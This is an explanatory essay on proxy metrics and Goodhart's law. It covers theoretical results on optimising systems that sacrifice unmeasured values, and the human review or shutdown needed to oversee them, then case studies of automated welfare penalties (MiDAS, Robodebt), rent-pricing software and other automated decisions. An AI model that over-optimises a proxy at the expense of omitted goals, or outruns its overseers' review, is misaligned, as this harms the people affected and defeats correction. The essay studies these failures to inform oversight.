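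The proof starts with any chosen level of value. Among the possible states that are at least that good, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, which raises the score. The new state must be below the chosen level, because no state at or above that level scores higher than the starting one. A system that keeps maximising the proxy will therefore end up below that level, wherever the designers set it.

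The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As the system accumulates revenue, each extra unit adds less value for the resources it takes, while the loss of diversity does as much harm as before or more. The theorem does not show when the harm begins, or that harm will occur if the system stops early or if the omitted attributes don't compete for the same resources. The mathematics also applies to people. Staff who pushed a metric just as relentlessly would do the same damage, though most offices never push that hard.

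Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let a person intervene at fixed intervals, each time seeing the state of the world and either supplying a new proxy or switching the system off. This alone guarantees very little, because if the system might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as this helps the proxy.

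With that assumption, the person can guarantee improvement by including in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the table, those are revenue and engagement quality, each worth seven times as much per unit as diversity or well-being. Midway through, all four are worth the same, and the person should stop the system. If the system can also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, the person can reach the best possible state through a suitable series of proxies.

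Each guarantee of improvement holds only near the state in which the person chose the proxy. The distance the system moves between reviews, which is its speed multiplied by the interval, therefore has to stay small. An agency that makes its software 20 times faster but still reviews the target once a month may break this condition.

The person in the theorem is also better informed than most managers. She knows what she values and can see all four attributes, including those that were too hard to include in the proxy. A monthly meeting, even of senior people, would not count as a review in this sense if it looked only at revenue and engagement figures.

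Later work examines proxies that contain errors, rather than proxies that leave something out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the harm depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, selecting people with ever higher scores becomes less informative but does no harm. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores can come mostly from error, and selecting on them can hurt the goal. Their calculations suggest that even when a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also warn that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings might produce such extreme errors.

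That analysis mostly assumes that the errors are unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the result stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. But in one of their examples, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and the goal falls towards zero as the metric rises. A welfare office would have this problem if the people with the most missed appointments were mostly in hospital. Penalising them would mean penalising the people least likely to be avoiding work.

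A proxy can also fail by rewarding a useful step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can lead a system to stay at that step and never reach the goal. For example, a training company might earn 100 points for getting somebody a job, then wait 30 weeks for its next client. It also earns 5 points for each week that a client spends on a course. Finding jobs brings in about 3 points a week, so the company earns more by keeping its client on the course indefinitely.

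*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises. In the recommendation example, a system that stopped halfway would have done as well as one with a perfect measure of well-being, but somebody would still have to know where the halfway point was.

### What an interpreter adds to the loop

An interpreter can lower the loop gain without understanding the metric. Suppose every 100 stopped benefit payments lead to 120 more missed appointments, because people can't pay their phone bills and miss calls, and the software stops a payment for each missed appointment. The gain is 1.2, and the number of penalties keeps growing. If a reviewer cancels 20% of them, the share of tickets that Steve Silva rejected in Modesto, the gain drops to 0.96 and the penalties eventually end, after about 2,500 stopped payments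 in all. A reviewer who cancelled half of them at random would lower the gain to 0.6 and the total to 250.

Getting outside information takes more work. An adviser who telephones the jobseeker learns something the attendance record doesn't contain, and a board that makes its own estimate of the company learns something the metric doesn't show. A reviewer who has only the software's figures can slow the loop down or reject cases, but can't tell which of two meanings a number has. Changing the target also takes authority, which a reviewer who cancels penalties may not have.

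Whether delay helps or harms depends on the loop. In a runaway loop like the booksellers', delay gives people more time to intervene. If each seller had needed a person's approval and updated its price once a week, the climb from $100 to $23 million would have taken a year. But when a loop is meant to correct an error, a slow response can make the error grow.

Suppose an office wants to keep 500 cases in its queue, and a sudden rush raises the queue to 600. Each week the office adjusts working hours to remove 80% of the excess shown in the latest figure it has, or to let the queue grow if that figure is below 500. Software acts on this week's figure, while a manager who has to approve the hours acts on one that is two weeks old.

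| Cases above or below the target | Week 0 | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 10 | Week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, current reading | +100 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager, two-week-old reading | +100 | +20 | −156 | +215 | −320 |

The manager applies the same rule as the software, and applies it correctly, but she keeps ordering overtime for a backlog that has already cleared, then sends people home while a new one builds up. With a two-week delay, the swings die away only if she corrects less than about 62% of the excess each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's limit on speed has a similar basis, since a person who reacts slowly can safely guide only a slow-moving system.

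Software that learns from old data can have the same fault. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, as might happen if drivers avoided a bridge whenever an app forecast a jam there. A model that retrains each day on the previous day's traffic predicts a jam, then no jam, then a jam, and never settles. One remedy is to give the latest reading less weight. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that models retrained on earlier rounds of data as well as the latest one settle in a broader class of problems, and reports that they settled faster in tests.

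For the office queue, it is probably better to let the software set the weekly hours and have the manager decide whether 500 is still the right target. She can take two weeks to decide without causing swings.

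## What happened when welfare penalties were automated?

Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia have let software penalise benefit claimants with little or no human interpretation. Three of these systems failed badly enough to prompt official reviews, and the figures in those reviews give a rough idea of how much harm came from removing people from the decisions. Some of the overall harm came from rules that would have done damage even if people had applied them.

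### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud and set penalties. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* explains why the agency wanted it. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor general also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The cost of these failures under the old system fell mostly on the state rather than on claimants.

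MiDAS looked for claimants who seemed to have worked in weeks for which they had drawn benefit. The agency often had only a claimant's total wages for a quarter, so it spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully claims benefit for the other seven. Her wages average about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in all seven weeks of her claim. The metric was the gap between her averaged and declared wages. A gap could trigger a fraud finding, which cut off her benefit and left her owing repayments, penalties and interest.

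In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide cases alone, and it later reviewed its fraud findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. In about 28,000 of them, the computer had selected the case and staff had played some part in the decision. The computer had handled the rest alone. This allows a rare comparison of penalties imposed with and without human involvement in the same programme and years.

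In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of the findings that the computer had made alone. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, 93% of these were wrong. By May 2017 the agency had also reviewed 14,454 of the findings that involved staff. It upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872 (47.5%).

In a larger count of 40,195 fully automated findings, 85% were wrong. The two percentages are compatible. If the 40,195 include the 22,427 findings, about 75% of the other 17,768 were wrong. The totals are harder to reconcile. The 28,000 cases with staff involvement and the 40,195 without it add up to more than 68,000, but the agency described 50,000 in May 2017. Presumably it either widened its review or moved cases from one group to the other. If it moved cases, the 47.5% may have changed too. On any of these figures, the findings that the computer made alone were wrong much more often than those with staff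 involvement.

That doesn't prove that the staff made the difference, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Claimants who answered the agency's letters may have been more likely to reach a member of staff, while those who never replied went straight through the software. If so, the software's findings would have rested on less evidence, and more of them would have been overturned on review even if staff had made them. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a click to a full investigation.

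A reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers were often unwilling to do. Some people who had cheated probably benefited from the missing records. The percentages therefore measure the share of fraud findings that the agency could not defend, which is still a serious failing.

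The agency attributed 72% of the interim reversals, or about 4,950 findings, to wage averaging. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as a way to show that somebody had worked in a particular week. Staff had been involved in all of these cases, yet the findings had still gone through. If the agency had never averaged wages and had made none of these findings, about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500 would have been reversed, or 20%, with the same staff working in the same way.

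Other reversals came from checks that an official at the interpretive step might have made at the start. In 15% of reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, they found relevant information in the file that had arrived after the decision. Together, these account for about 1,550 overturned findings.

Carr reports that the findings led the state to take money from people's wages and seize their tax refunds. Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some were still failing credit checks years later. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of nearly $7,000 each before any legal costs.

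Carr also states that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That is probably too high, since the agency said it was reviewing 40,000 people's cases, and it upheld more than half of the staff-assisted findings it had reached by May 2017. Many of the accused had not yet paid anything. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the cases it reversed in the interim review, and it paid out $722,093, or roughly $800 a case.

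Michigan Public reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Accusing more innocent people would increase the fund just as catching more fraud would, so its growth could easily be mistaken for a sign that the system is catching more fraud.

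### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's prudential regulator. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the department averaged yearly totals from the tax office and looked for people who seemed to have earned more than they had reported. The metric was the difference between averaged and reported income, and the penalty was a debt notice.

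Suppose a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and has no income for the second half. She reports having no income and correctly receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under this example's invented rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| Invented figures, per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
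|---|---|---|
| Real income | $1,600 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 (no claim) | $600 |
| Benefit due on her real income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | $250 | $250 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $350 |

The calculation gives her a debt of 13 times $350, or $4,550, although she reported everything accurately and was paid what she was due. By the same arithmetic, she should also have received $250 a fortnight while she was working, but she never claimed that money, so it doesn't reduce the debt.

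If she had earned $800 every fortnight, the average would have been right. Averaging gets fortnightly income wrong for people who move in and out of work, and they often need unemployment benefit. It is accurate for people with steady wages, who seldom need the benefit, so a check on the general population might have found it fairly accurate.

An official could reasonably open a file because of a mismatch between the two sets of figures. An official who then asked for payslips would have seen the 13 fortnights without pay. Robodebt's software issued a debt notice based on the mismatch without this check. The royal commission into the scheme described a set of business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data it received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

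Dropping the step also removed the limit on how many notices the government could send. The scheme began with a limited release, but in the weeks before Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reports. If one official took an hour to request and read the payslips behind each notice, the work would take more than 500 full-time staff. Having to hire them would have given the department a strong reason to start with the most likely cases.

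Recipients had to find the evidence to contest a debt themselves. Someone disputing a 2010–11 debt at the end of 2016 might have needed wage records that were six years old. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims higher, at 433,000, which may include people who received a notice but never paid. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

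The government gave up debts based solely on income averaging in November 2019, and the next year it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging even in part. In *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Robodebt Royal Commission concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. The report also discusses the "unreality" of the projected savings and what the government spent on running the scheme and cancelling the debts.

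In a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, the commission found that the automation used at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This is the most direct official support for the idea that removing people caused the damage. But the finding is about harm, which depended on volume as well as accuracy, and the commission also blames careless design and the suppression of concerns in the same passage.

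### Demerits in the Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's demerit scheme for jobseekers, began in July 2018. It doesn't use averaging, and people make several of the decisions. Private companies, which the government pays to help people find work, decide whether a jobseeker had a valid reason for each missed obligation, and record a demerit if she didn't. The jobseeker starts in a Green Zone and moves through a Warning Zone to a Penalty Zone. The table shows the framework as it was before the government began to suspend parts of it in 2024.

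| Event | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First unexcused failure | The provider finds no valid reason | One demerit and a move to the Warning Zone |
| Third demerit | The provider interviews the jobseeker about whether she can meet her obligations | She stays in the Warning Zone or returns to Green |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia, the payments agency, makes its own assessment | She enters the Penalty Zone or returns to Green |
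| First failure in the Penalty Zone | A Services Australia official finds no reasonable excuse | She loses one week's payment |
| Second failure in the Penalty Zone | The same | She loses two weeks' payment |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | The same | The system cancels her payment; she must wait four weeks and reapply |

The provider's role creates some tension because the same company both helps and polices the jobseeker. Demerits are meant to identify people who persistently refuse to do what they can, but some people get them because they are ill, homeless or confused by the instructions.

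At the cancellation stage, the official spoke to the jobseeker and decided whether she had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that she didn't, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. Until April 2022 this matched the law, which said the government must reduce or cancel the payment in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether losing the payment was an appropriate response to what the jobseeker had done. An explanatory document gave the example of somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

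Neither the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) nor Services Australia changed the software or the instructions to staff after the amendment, so officials kept asking about excuses and the computer kept cancelling payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR's policy staff, who had asked for the amendment, meant it to support existing practice and assumed that the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked what the removal of "must" would mean, but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing needed to change.

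The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful payment cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, when the department paused cancellations of this type. Each cancellation cost the recipient at least four weeks' income. The payment was already below the poverty line, which one estimate put at $978 a fortnight for a single adult. At least 24% of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but 16% of those using the employment service.

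DEWR decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the new discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation 651 times, for an average of about $1,440. Since 964 people were affected, this suggests that roughly two-thirds of them would have kept their payments if officials had considered their cases properly. The estimate is loose because DEWR made these judgements up to three years late and also required evidence of a loss. The Ombudsman thought the process unfair to claimants, so the true share may be higher.

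Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone. Its staff rejected 27% of them (about 4,900) after talking to the jobseeker. The agency recorded its reasons for most of that period. In 21% of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had misunderstood the requirement, often doing the right thing on the wrong day or in the wrong place, and in 7% there had been no failure.

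But by then the jobseeker's payment had stopped. In the Green and Warning Zones, she had five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before a suspension took effect, which is action unless overridden on the five-step scale. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended her payment as soon as the provider reported a failure, which is action followed by an appeal. Many jobseekers therefore had to make their case to an official while they had no income.

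Suspensions continued after the pause in cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, cites DEWR data showing that providers issued 618,000 suspension notices in one July–September quarter, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. Many notices would not have led to lost money, because jobseekers outside the Penalty Zone had five days to respond.

Two programming faults also kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, affecting 1,165 jobseekers. The repair introduced a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. A fourth, present since 2018, moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before their assessments were complete. In 2025 the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole system and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. It found that the software had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. According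 to a statement carried by Medianet (2025), newly revealed failures affected more than 10,000 people.

### Where the framework stands now

DEWR had suspended most of the framework's harsher penalties by March 2025. In December 2025 it announced funding to add human decision-makers to the process. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that someone will consider a jobseeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any domestic violence, before any decision to reduce or cancel their payment for failing to meet obligations.

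DEWR reports that two elements resumed on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel the payment of someone who has been suspended and does not get back in touch within four weeks, a requirement known as reconnection. It can also suspend the payment of someone who refuses suitable work. In August, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, had said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the restart would depend on successful testing of the software, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards.

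The penalties behind the 964 unlawful cancellations remain paused, as do reductions for repeated failures and cancellations for refusing or losing a job. DEWR expects to bring them back in early 2027. Duggan links their return to the government's commitment to human involvement in "key parts" of the process and to the proper use of discretion where the law requires it. This promise is narrower than December's, which covered any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for such failures.

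The rule on reconnection may have affected many more people than the cancellations the Ombudsman investigated. The second Ombudsman report notes concerns about cancellations under this rule, and cites a Guardian article about an analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. In October 2026, the department restarted these cancellations and began sending out batches of invitations to claim compensation. It had consulted on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that the 2022 law required, but had not yet adopted it.

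### Bad rules and missing judgement

Imagining a change to only one of the two causes helps separate them. If Robodebt's software had used real fortnightly wages, the woman in the example would have had no debt, even if no official had looked at her file. If officials had replaced the software but treated averages as proof, she would still have had a debt of $4,550. Something close to this second change happened in Michigan, where staff let thousands of averaged findings through. Most of the false accusations based on averaging are therefore evidence of a bad rule, though automation greatly increased their number.

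A better rule would not have helped someone who went to the right appointment on the wrong day. The framework already excused people who were ill or in crisis, but a provider's record of a missed appointment did not contain the reason, so an official had to ask for it. The best evidence here for what an interpreter adds is the 27% of failures that Services Australia rejected and the Michigan findings that were overturned after a call to the claimant. The 964 cancellations also support this. The law was more lenient than the software, and someone only had to decide whether the penalty fitted the case. These cancellations are the clearest example of missing judgement in the three systems, though they involve by far the fewest people.

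A person was involved in all 964 cases. The official who recorded the failure could accept or reject an excuse, but neither the software nor the instructions allowed her to say that the excuse was poor and the penalty still too harsh. Whether anyone can exercise judgement therefore depends less on how many people are involved in a decision than on which questions they can answer and whether the system waits for their answers.

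Human judgement brought problems too. In the interviews that the Ombudsman examined, the result depended most on how well jobseekers could argue their case and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their circumstances. That will have hurt people with poor English or a mental illness, who were also among those most likely to need an exception. The over-representation of First Nations people among those whose payments were cancelled can't be blamed on the software alone, because staff at private providers recorded the demerits that put people at risk, and officials decided whether to accept their excuses.

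These three systems also became well known because they failed, and automated benefit systems that pay people correctly do not prompt public inquiries. The three cases can therefore illustrate how harm arises, but not how often. Some automation works. In the Dutch evidence, full expert-system support improved the legal quality of decisions.

They offer less support for the idea that staff kept the metric itself from drifting. Michigan's staff worked with averaged wages but did not get the practice stopped. Services Australia officials rejected more than a quarter of the failures that reached them. In the three months from July 2024, they found that 51% of the jobseekers they assessed could not meet the obligations their providers had set. Either figure might have led DEWR to ask whether demerits measured unwillingness to work at all. The Ombudsman could not establish how the department used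 the overturn rates.

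## What happens when metrics set prices and divide resources?

A tenant who gets a high rent quote may not know that software produced it, whereas someone who gets a debt notice knows that an agency has accused her of something. No one has to explain the quote to the tenant. She can refuse the offer and look elsewhere, but that helps only if other nearby landlords set their rents independently.

### How RealPage's software arrives at a rent

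RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to the owners and managers of large apartment buildings. The US government sued RealPage under antitrust law in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The amended complaint, the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes how two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), turned lease data into prices. RealPage later settled with the federal government without a trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

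Each landlord agreed to send RealPage private details of every lease, updated nightly, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited the building or applied to live there. Landlords knew that the software would use these details to recommend rents to their competitors. Landlords used the two products for about 3 million flats, but RealPage also drew on data from its other programs, which brought the total to more than 16 million flats. It also phoned landlords over 50,000 times a month to collect more data.

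To price a building's one-bedroom flats, for example, AIRM forecasts how many will fall empty and how many people will apply for them, then checks whether the building is signing leases as fast as expected. The software recommends a lower rent if leasing is behind and a higher one if it is ahead. It also recommends an increase if leasing is on course but competitors' rents have gone up, so that the building keeps its position in the local market. It bases the size of the change on an estimate of how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, which draws partly on leases at similar buildings.

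The software could recommend rents above the range at comparable buildings, but never below it. If those rents ran from $1,400 to $1,700, the lowest rent it would recommend was $1,400.

Each morning, a property manager reviewed the software's recommended rent and could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The software then calculated a price for every flat, based on the flat's view, how long it had been empty and when the new lease would end. If many leases were due to expire in the same month, the software raised the price of any new lease ending then, to avoid having too many empty flats in the building at once. It never lowered the price of a lease ending in a month when few others expired. If the landlord used a setting called market seasonality, this adjustment also used the expiry dates of competitors' leases. Private data about competitors could therefore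 affect rents even in a building whose manager rejected every recommendation.

A setting called auto-accept put a recommendation into effect without the manager having to look at it, as long as the change fell within certain limits, by default 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Under those limits alone, a $1,500 rent could pass $2,000 in four weeks without anyone approving a change. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch auto-accept on with limits of 0%, so that it had no effect at first and the adviser only had to talk them into wider limits later.

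### What it took to reject a recommendation

A manager could accept all the day's recommended prices at once, but she could reject them only one by one, with "specific business commentary" for each. She had to cite something that the model couldn't account for, such as construction nearby. Her reasons usually went to a RealPage pricing adviser, and if the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to her regional manager.

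Requiring written reasons for overrides could have improved the software by recording where the model was missing something. An adviser who quietly excuses a missed appointment leaves no such record. But according to the government, RealPage designed the process to make landlords comply.

By RealPage's measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of its recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent came within 1% of it. The Department of Justice argues that this measure understates the software's influence, because more than 85% of final rents came within 5% of the recommendation.

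The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the software recommends raising a $1,500 rent by 3%, to $1,545, and the manager leaves it at $1,500, she has rejected the recommendation but is still within 5% of it. The useful comparison is between the rent she charged and the rent she would have charged without seeing a recommendation, and neither percentage measures that.

The manager probably helped tenants most by cutting the rent when flats stood empty. RealPage told landlords that its product helped to curb their instinct to lower prices dramatically in a weak market. A landlord may see such a cut as a panicky mistake, but it is also how competition brings rents down. This works even if the manager doesn't care about tenants, as long as she worries about empty flats.

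People also used their discretion against tenants. The government alleges that competing landlords called and emailed each other about rents for years. In September 2021, a property manager at Cortland, one of the landlords it sued, told a colleague about calling two competitors for their prices before deciding how to respond to YieldStar's recommendations. The manager looked beyond the software's figure, as a careful interpreter should, but got the information from firms that were supposed to be competing with Cortland.

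The software's recommendations could also feed back into its data. Competitors' rents normally indicate what tenants are willing to pay. If the competitors use the same software, their rents partly reflect its earlier recommendations, and an increase at one building can lead it to recommend an increase at another. Tenants can weaken this feedback by moving away or sharing a flat, but only up to a point, because they need somewhere to live.

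### What the settlements changed

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the government's settlement with RealPage. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the agreed terms, and its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains them.

| What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
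|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Managers had to justify every rejection, and advisers could take disputes to their bosses | RealPage may not impede rejections or reward landlords for accepting |
| Recommendations could go above the local range of rents but not below it | Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the range as they can rise above it |
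| Competitors' private data shaped each day's recommendation | Recommendations must rely on the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage trained its models on competitors' private data | Competitors' data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment expires after seven. RealPage admitted nothing, and according to RISMedia it has consistently denied breaking the law and said that the changes were "already made or planned".

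The settlement protects a manager's ability to reject a recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to review recommendations. A landlord can still turn on auto-accept and set very wide limits. For tenants, the restrictions on data probably matter more, because they apply whether or not a person reviews the rent. Landlords may also keep records of why they overrode the software, which would help anyone trying to find the model's errors.

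WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims. Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 landlords in late 2022, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. On 15 October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that they deny wrongdoing and that the tenants' claims against RealPage continue.

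The formula for dividing the settlement money uses estimates that tenants overpaid by 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. No court has found that the software raised rents.

### Petrol prices after the software arrived

Evidence that pricing software can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations, where the software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know when each station adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

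Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, for example if well-run stations were both more profitable and quicker to buy software. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Headquarters chooses for stations nationwide, so its decision should depend little on conditions at any one of them. The results could still be wrong if a brand changed something else that affected margins, such as its marketing, at the same time.

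In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins did not change if one station adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. If the margin had been 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would have cost drivers another 2.8 cents a litre.

The pattern looks more like weaker competition than better demand forecasting, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. It doesn't show that anyone agreed to fix prices, because two stations' programs could respond to each other's price cuts so quickly that neither station gains by cutting.

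The study can't show whether human review would have kept prices down, because it has no data on who approved them. Its method may even miss the stations where people intervened most. If a manager vetoed nearly every change, her station's prices might never show the abrupt break, and the study would class it as a non-adopter. A proper test would compare stations that use the same software, some with human review and some without.

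Review may also not have helped drivers, because a petrol station's owner buys pricing software to raise margins, and a manager who notices a higher margin would see that it is working as intended. By contrast, an official who telephones a benefit claimant may discover that the penalty is a mistake, and cancelling it is part of her job.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to divide hours of home care. Its Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled and older people wash, dress and eat at home. Before 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours. From then on, a nurse still visited, but an algorithm used her answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. She could not raise the number, even if she thought it was too low.

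Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a questionnaire and an algorithm replaced nurses' judgement in setting her hours. Both were proxies for how much help a person needed. Some insurers similarly use predicted lengths of stay to decide how long to pay for a patient's care. The argument for the change was that it would make decisions more consistent, since two nurses could give similar people different hours, and a person who argued well might get more than a neighbour who didn't.

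But the state's software was not applying its own rules correctly. Lecher reported two errors that the litigation revealed. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems, and the software mishandled cerebral palsy. The second error affected hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. A nurse who could still set the hours might have raised them for an individual without learning that the code was wrong. Finding the cause took lawyers who could question the people responsible for the system.

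In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected a group of beneficiaries from the cuts. The next year, a county judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice. Neither ruling decided how many hours of care anyone needed. Arkansas could, in principle, have given proper notice and reintroduced the same formula, but it moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

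### Forced sales in minutes

On the night of 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Many traders had borrowed money to make larger bets. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the debt by a safe margin, an exchange's software forcibly closes the position, which is called a liquidation. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in about a day. The true total may have been higher, because exchanges don't publish every liquidation.

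A further problem at Binance, the largest exchange, was that it valued collateral using prices from its own market, even for tokens that also traded elsewhere. One of these, USDe, is designed to stay close to a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while remaining much nearer a dollar on other markets.

Suppose a trader has borrowed $7,500 against 10,000 of these tokens, and the exchange sells the collateral if its value falls below 110% of the loan, or $8,250. The sale begins when the price on the exchange falls below 82.5 cents, even if the tokens still trade for nearly $1 on other markets. The sale lowers the exchange's price further, which can bring another trader's collateral below the threshold. The software then correctly applies its rule to a price that its previous sales have helped to lower.

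Binance later paid about $283 million to users who had lost money because it had undervalued USDe and two other tokens as collateral, and it changed how it calculated their prices. Days before the crash, it had announced a better pricing method for two of the three tokens, but the change had not yet taken effect. Revising the metric took days, whereas the loop did its damage in under an hour.

The pricing fault explains only part of the night's losses. Binance said that the wider market had reached its lowest point before the three tokens lost their usual value. The compensation equals about 1.5% of CoinGlass's total, but this comparison is rough because the total counts the full size of the positions, while the compensation covers users' losses. Most traders who lost money had borrowed too much before a large fall in prices.

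Exchanges have a legitimate reason to liquidate automatically. If an exchange waited for someone to consider each trader's circumstances, the collateral could lose its value and leave the exchange or its other customers to cover the debt.

### Insurance that pays without a claim

The case for automatic triggers is stronger when they pay people. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays when a measurement such as rainfall or wind speed crosses an agreed threshold. Nobody has to inspect the damage, so the money can arrive quickly, and an insurer that wants to delay has little to dispute. Cheating is hard because a farmer can't alter a satellite's rainfall record. She also keeps her incentive to save what she can of her crop, since a good harvest won't reduce her payment.

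After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, the Caribbean's regional catastrophe insurer, CCRIF, paid the government $70.8 million within about two weeks. A World Bank catastrophe bond, under which investors lose their money if a storm meets set conditions, also paid out its full $150 million. The same bond had paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl seriously damaged the island in July 2024, because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough to meet the conditions.

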